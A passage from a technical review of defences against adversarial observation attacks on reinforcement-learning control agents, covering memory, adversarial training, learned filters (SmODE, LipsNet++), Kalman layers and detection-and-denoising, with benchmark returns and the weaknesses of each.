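Memory alone gave little protection against attacks. With ordinary training, the LSTM raised the worst-case return slightly in three tasks and lowered it in HalfCheetah. It also reduced the return without an attack on Walker2d from 4,472 to 2,785. Memory probably helped so little because these agents trained only on correct observations.

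Adversarial training made a larger difference, raising the worst-case return of agents without memory by 340 to 2,830 points. Adding an LSTM raised it by a further 248 to 1,006 points. The smaller gains are uncertain. On HalfCheetah, for example, the LSTM added 315 points, but returns varied so much between episodes that a difference this large between two 50-episode means could be due to chance.

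The strength of the training attacker also matters. In an earlier method, agents trained against a weaker, gradient-based attack had a worst-case return of 291 on Hopper, less than half that of the undefended agent.

Memory is also not always the best addition. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the memoryless agent with the penalty did better under attack than the LSTM agent with ATLA, but its clean return on HalfCheetah was only 3,632, compared with 5,766 for the LSTM agent. Combining the LSTM, ATLA and the penalty gave the highest worst-case return in every task and raised the clean return on HalfCheetah to 6,157.

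### Memory in later work

Researchers still use ATLA as a baseline. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) includes it among the methods for training policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Worst-case returns have not improved dramatically. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) tested WocaR, a training method from 2022, on Hopper with the same budget of 0.075. WocaR's return was 3,629 without an attack and 1,171 under the worst of six attacks, close to the 1,224 of the LSTM agent with ATLA. The comparison is rough because the sets of attacks differed and WocaR's worst-case return had a standard deviation of about 1,000.

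Much of this later work omits memory. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for instance, defines the policy as a function of the current perturbed observation alone. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that this restriction lowers reward, because an agent with memory can detect and exploit patterns in the sequence of observations.

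That paper also addresses the main weakness of the grid example, where the attacker could not respond to the new controller. It gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria between agents and attackers when the policies may depend on history. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy. The "epsilon" in the title is this small amount, not the attack budget.

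### SmODE: a low-pass filter with a variable time constant

A fixed filter has to compromise between removing noise and responding quickly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, try to avoid the compromise with a network called SmODE, whose neurons filter heavily in some states and lightly in others. They start from the equation of a simple low-pass filter:

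dx/dt = (I − x)/τ

Here I is the input, x is the filter's output and τ is its *time constant*. The output moves towards the input, and a larger τ makes it move more slowly. Solving the equation in steps of length Δ, with the semi-implicit method that Wang and colleagues use, gives the exponential average with α = Δ/(τ + Δ). Its lag is τ/Δ steps, so with a fixed τ more smoothing always means more delay. SmODE replaces 1/τ with a learned positive function f, and replaces the input with a learned function g:

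dx/dt = f · (g − x)

Both functions depend on the neuron's inputs and its current state. With one update per time step of length 1, f = 0.25 would give a lag of four steps and f = 4 a lag of a quarter of a step. A robot could therefore, in principle, smooth its readings while walking steadily and respond at once when it stumbles. The relation between f and this smoothing is less direct in practice, because the neurons form three layers inside the policy network and filter its internal values rather than the observations, and because the network updates them six times per step.

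SmODE's training adds two penalties to the usual objective. One keeps f small, which increases filtering, and the other keeps g close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of g limits how fast a neuron's state can change. SmODE therefore limits the speed of change as a moving average does, but it learns the limit.

They compared SmODE with an ordinary network and two alternatives, the liquid time-constant network (LTC) and LipsNet. LTC's neurons also have a variable time constant, while LipsNet limits how sharply the action responds to the observation. The following table shows mean returns at the higher of two levels of Gaussian noise.

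| Network | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,597 | 1,108 | 197 | 10,567 |
| LTC | 2,352 | 1,398 | 1,084 | 10,578 |
| LipsNet | 4,981 | 1,787 | 1,532 | 10,715 |
| SmODE | 5,037 | 2,532 | 1,677 | 10,746 |

SmODE's return on Walker2d was more than three times that of the ordinary network, but LipsNet came within 56 points of SmODE. LTC, which has variable time constants but no comparable limit on sensitivity, gained much less. Most of the improvement on Walker2d may therefore come from a less sensitive policy rather than from filtering over time. The Hopper results are better evidence for combining the two, since SmODE scored over 700 points more than LipsNet there.

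The pattern was similar on a simulated double lane change with ten decisions per second. At the highest noise level, the return was −0.93 for SmODE, −1.11 for LipsNet and −3.09 for an ordinary network (closer to zero is better). The average change in action between steps was 82 per cent smaller with SmODE than with the ordinary network.

None of these tests included an attacker. Random noise is a poor substitute for one, since the learned attackers of Zhang and colleagues did far more damage than random noise with the same perturbation budget.

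SmODE may create a weakness that a fixed moving average does not, because its filtering depends on the inputs that the attacker perturbs. An attacker who knows this could raise f to pass a false reading through the filter faster, or lower it to slow the agent's response when it needs to react. Testing whether the trained networks allow this would require an adaptive attack.

SmODE also takes two to three times as long to train as an ordinary network. It replaces the policy network, so designers cannot simply add it to an existing policy.

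### The trainable Fourier filter in LipsNet++

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates filtering from control, which SmODE combines. A filter layer processes the observations, and a controller layer turns the filtered observation into an action.

The filter layer uses a Fourier transform to split the last N observations into oscillations of different frequencies. It multiplies each oscillation by a learned number from a *filter matrix* and then transforms the result back into an observation. A penalty during training pushes the entries of the matrix towards zero, which favours keeping only the frequencies that help the network earn reward. A moving average also scales each frequency separately, but the scaling depends only on the window length.

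The controller layer is trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the filtered observation. The penalty lowers the policy's Lipschitz constant, and pendulum experiments by Barbara and colleagues suggest that a lower constant also helps a policy tolerate delay.

A small example shows how choosing frequencies can reduce the lag. Suppose the filter uses four observations and removes only the fastest oscillation, which alternates at every step. The filtered value of the newest observation is then

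xₜ = 0.75 · õₜ + 0.25 · õₜ₋₁ − 0.25 · õₜ₋₂ + 0.25 · õₜ₋₃

This filter completely removes an alternating perturbation and lags a steadily changing reading by only half a step. A moving average with a window of four also removes the perturbation, but lags by one and a half steps.

The drawback is that the negative weight lets the filter amplify some perturbations. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.5, so an attacker who perturbs four successive readings by +ε, −ε, +ε and +ε shifts the filtered value by 1.5ε. A moving average never amplifies a perturbation, though both filters pass a constant one in full. The trained weights of LipsNet++ will differ from those in the example, but anyone with a copy of the network can calculate its worst case in the same way.

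Song and colleagues tested LipsNet++ in simulation and on a miniature vehicle. In one run with strong sensor noise, a vehicle with an ordinary network crashed, while one with LipsNet++ completed the task. They claim state-of-the-art action smoothness and robustness to noise, but not robustness to attackers. LipsNet++ can replace the policy network in PPO, SAC and most other *actor-critic* algorithms, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, but a DQN has no separate policy network.

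*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) trains a policy to act smoothly without filtering past observations. A training penalty pulls the action in each state towards the average action over all the states that could have followed the previous one. This adds no lag because the average is over possible current states, not past observations.

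### Kalman filter layers

A Kalman filter predicts the current state and then corrects the prediction with the newest observation. How far it corrects depends on how uncertain each of the two is. For a single number x with variance P, the steps are:

prediction: x⁻ₜ = a · xₜ₋₁ + b · uₜ₋₁,  P⁻ₜ = a² · Pₜ₋₁ + q

weight: Kₜ = P⁻ₜ/(P⁻ₜ + rₜ)

correction: xₜ = x⁻ₜ + Kₜ · (õₜ − x⁻ₜ),  Pₜ = (1 − Kₜ) · P⁻ₜ

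The constants a and b describe how the state changes by itself and in response to an input u, such as the last action. The variance q measures how unpredictable those changes are, and rₜ is the noise variance of the newest observation. If the prediction has variance 1, an observation with variance 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with variance 9 gets a weight of 0.1.

If a = 1, there is no input, and q and r stay constant, the weight K settles at a fixed value and the Kalman filter becomes an exponential average with α = K. For example, K settles at 0.5 when q = r/2. With a good model of movement, a Kalman filter can avoid the lag of an exponential average.

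*Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2024) turns these equations into a network layer. The layer applies them to learned features of the history and estimates rₜ separately at each step. SAC trains the layer and the policy together to maximise the return.

For comparison, they trained a network without the correction step, whose memory works like an exponential moving average. On nine simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise, adding the Kalman correction significantly improved the overall score. Three other kinds of sequence model did not improve significantly on the averaging network, and each failed to learn some tasks. Without noise, the averaging network fell well short of an agent that received the true state in some tasks, but the Kalman network generally matched that agent,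 so learned filtering need not reduce the clean return.

But the advantage varied by task. The averaging network was more robust to noise in a running task, and the Kalman correction lowered the return in a task with a four-legged robot. Luis and colleagues suggest that the robot's larger observation may need more tuning.

Luis and colleagues also report that the Kalman network copes with "adversarial episodes", but these involve no attacker. In that task, the agent draws noisy numbers, with a penalty for each draw, and must decide whether their mean is above or below zero. In the episode shown, which they picked by hand, the mean is negative but the first two numbers happen to be large and positive. The averaging network gave the wrong answer after four numbers, while the Kalman network kept drawing and eventually answered correctly.

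A deliberate attack would be harder to withstand. The equations assume that errors average zero and are independent from step to step, so they offer no protection against a constant offset. The layer estimates each observation's noise from data the attacker has perturbed, so an attacker might be able to make a false reading look reliable. The network also passes the newest observation to the policy unfiltered, so a perturbation of that observation reaches the policy at full strength, whereas a three-step average would cut it to a third.

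### Detecting and replacing perturbed observations

Detection and denoising is the learned defence that designers would use most like a moving average, because it leaves the trained policy unchanged. It also has the most evidence that it works against attackers. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) puts two recurrent autoencoders in front of the policy.

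The *detector* learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations. It raises an alarm if any number in its reconstruction differs from the corresponding number in the newest observation by more than a threshold. The *denoiser* then estimates the true observation from the sequence so far, and the policy receives this estimate. If there is no alarm, the policy receives the newest observation unchanged and without delay, unlike with a moving average.

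Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on recorded observations with perturbations added afterwards, so no robot had to act under attack during training. They tested a PPO agent and a TD3 agent for each of five simulated robots, under four kinds of attack. The defence raised the return in all 40 cases and kept between 91 and 100 per cent of the clean return. The following table gives the lowest mean return under the four attacks, with an ATLA agent trained by PPO for comparison.

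| Robot | ATLA (PPO) | Defended PPO | Defended TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,761 | 2,615 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 1,430 | 1,393 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,617 | 3,765 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 1,042 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 2,719 | 1,695 | 4,042 |

The defended agents beat ATLA in five of ten comparisons, but four of those wins came from TD3 agents. When both methods used PPO, the defence won only on Hopper. The results therefore support using the defence to protect a strong existing policy more than using it to replace adversarial training.

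Under an attack that maximises the change in action, the denoiser's estimates had a mean absolute error of between 15 and 41 per cent of the attack budget, depending on the agent.

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to mislead the detector, denoiser and policy together. The largest additional loss was 28 per cent, for the TD3 agent on Ant. But in 23 of the 40 cases, the agent earned a higher return than under the ordinary attack. An informed attacker could use the ordinary attack instead, so these adaptive attacks cannot have been close to the strongest possible. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of adaptive attacks partly to the random sampling inside the autoencoders and partly to the need to mislead several networks at once.

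The tests may also have favoured a defence that relies on history. The attackers perturbed an observation only when the agent's expected future reward was low, which could leave correct observations between the perturbed ones. A perturbation present from the first step would leave the denoiser no correct history to use. Newer attacks target this reliance on history. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that generates realistic false observations consistent with the preceding history.

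The defence needs recorded observations, two additional networks for each policy, and access to either the policy's gradients or an estimate of its Q-values, none of which a moving average requires. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since both defences work with the same unmodified policy. The most useful comparison would test both defences against a constant offset and against an attacker trained separately for each.
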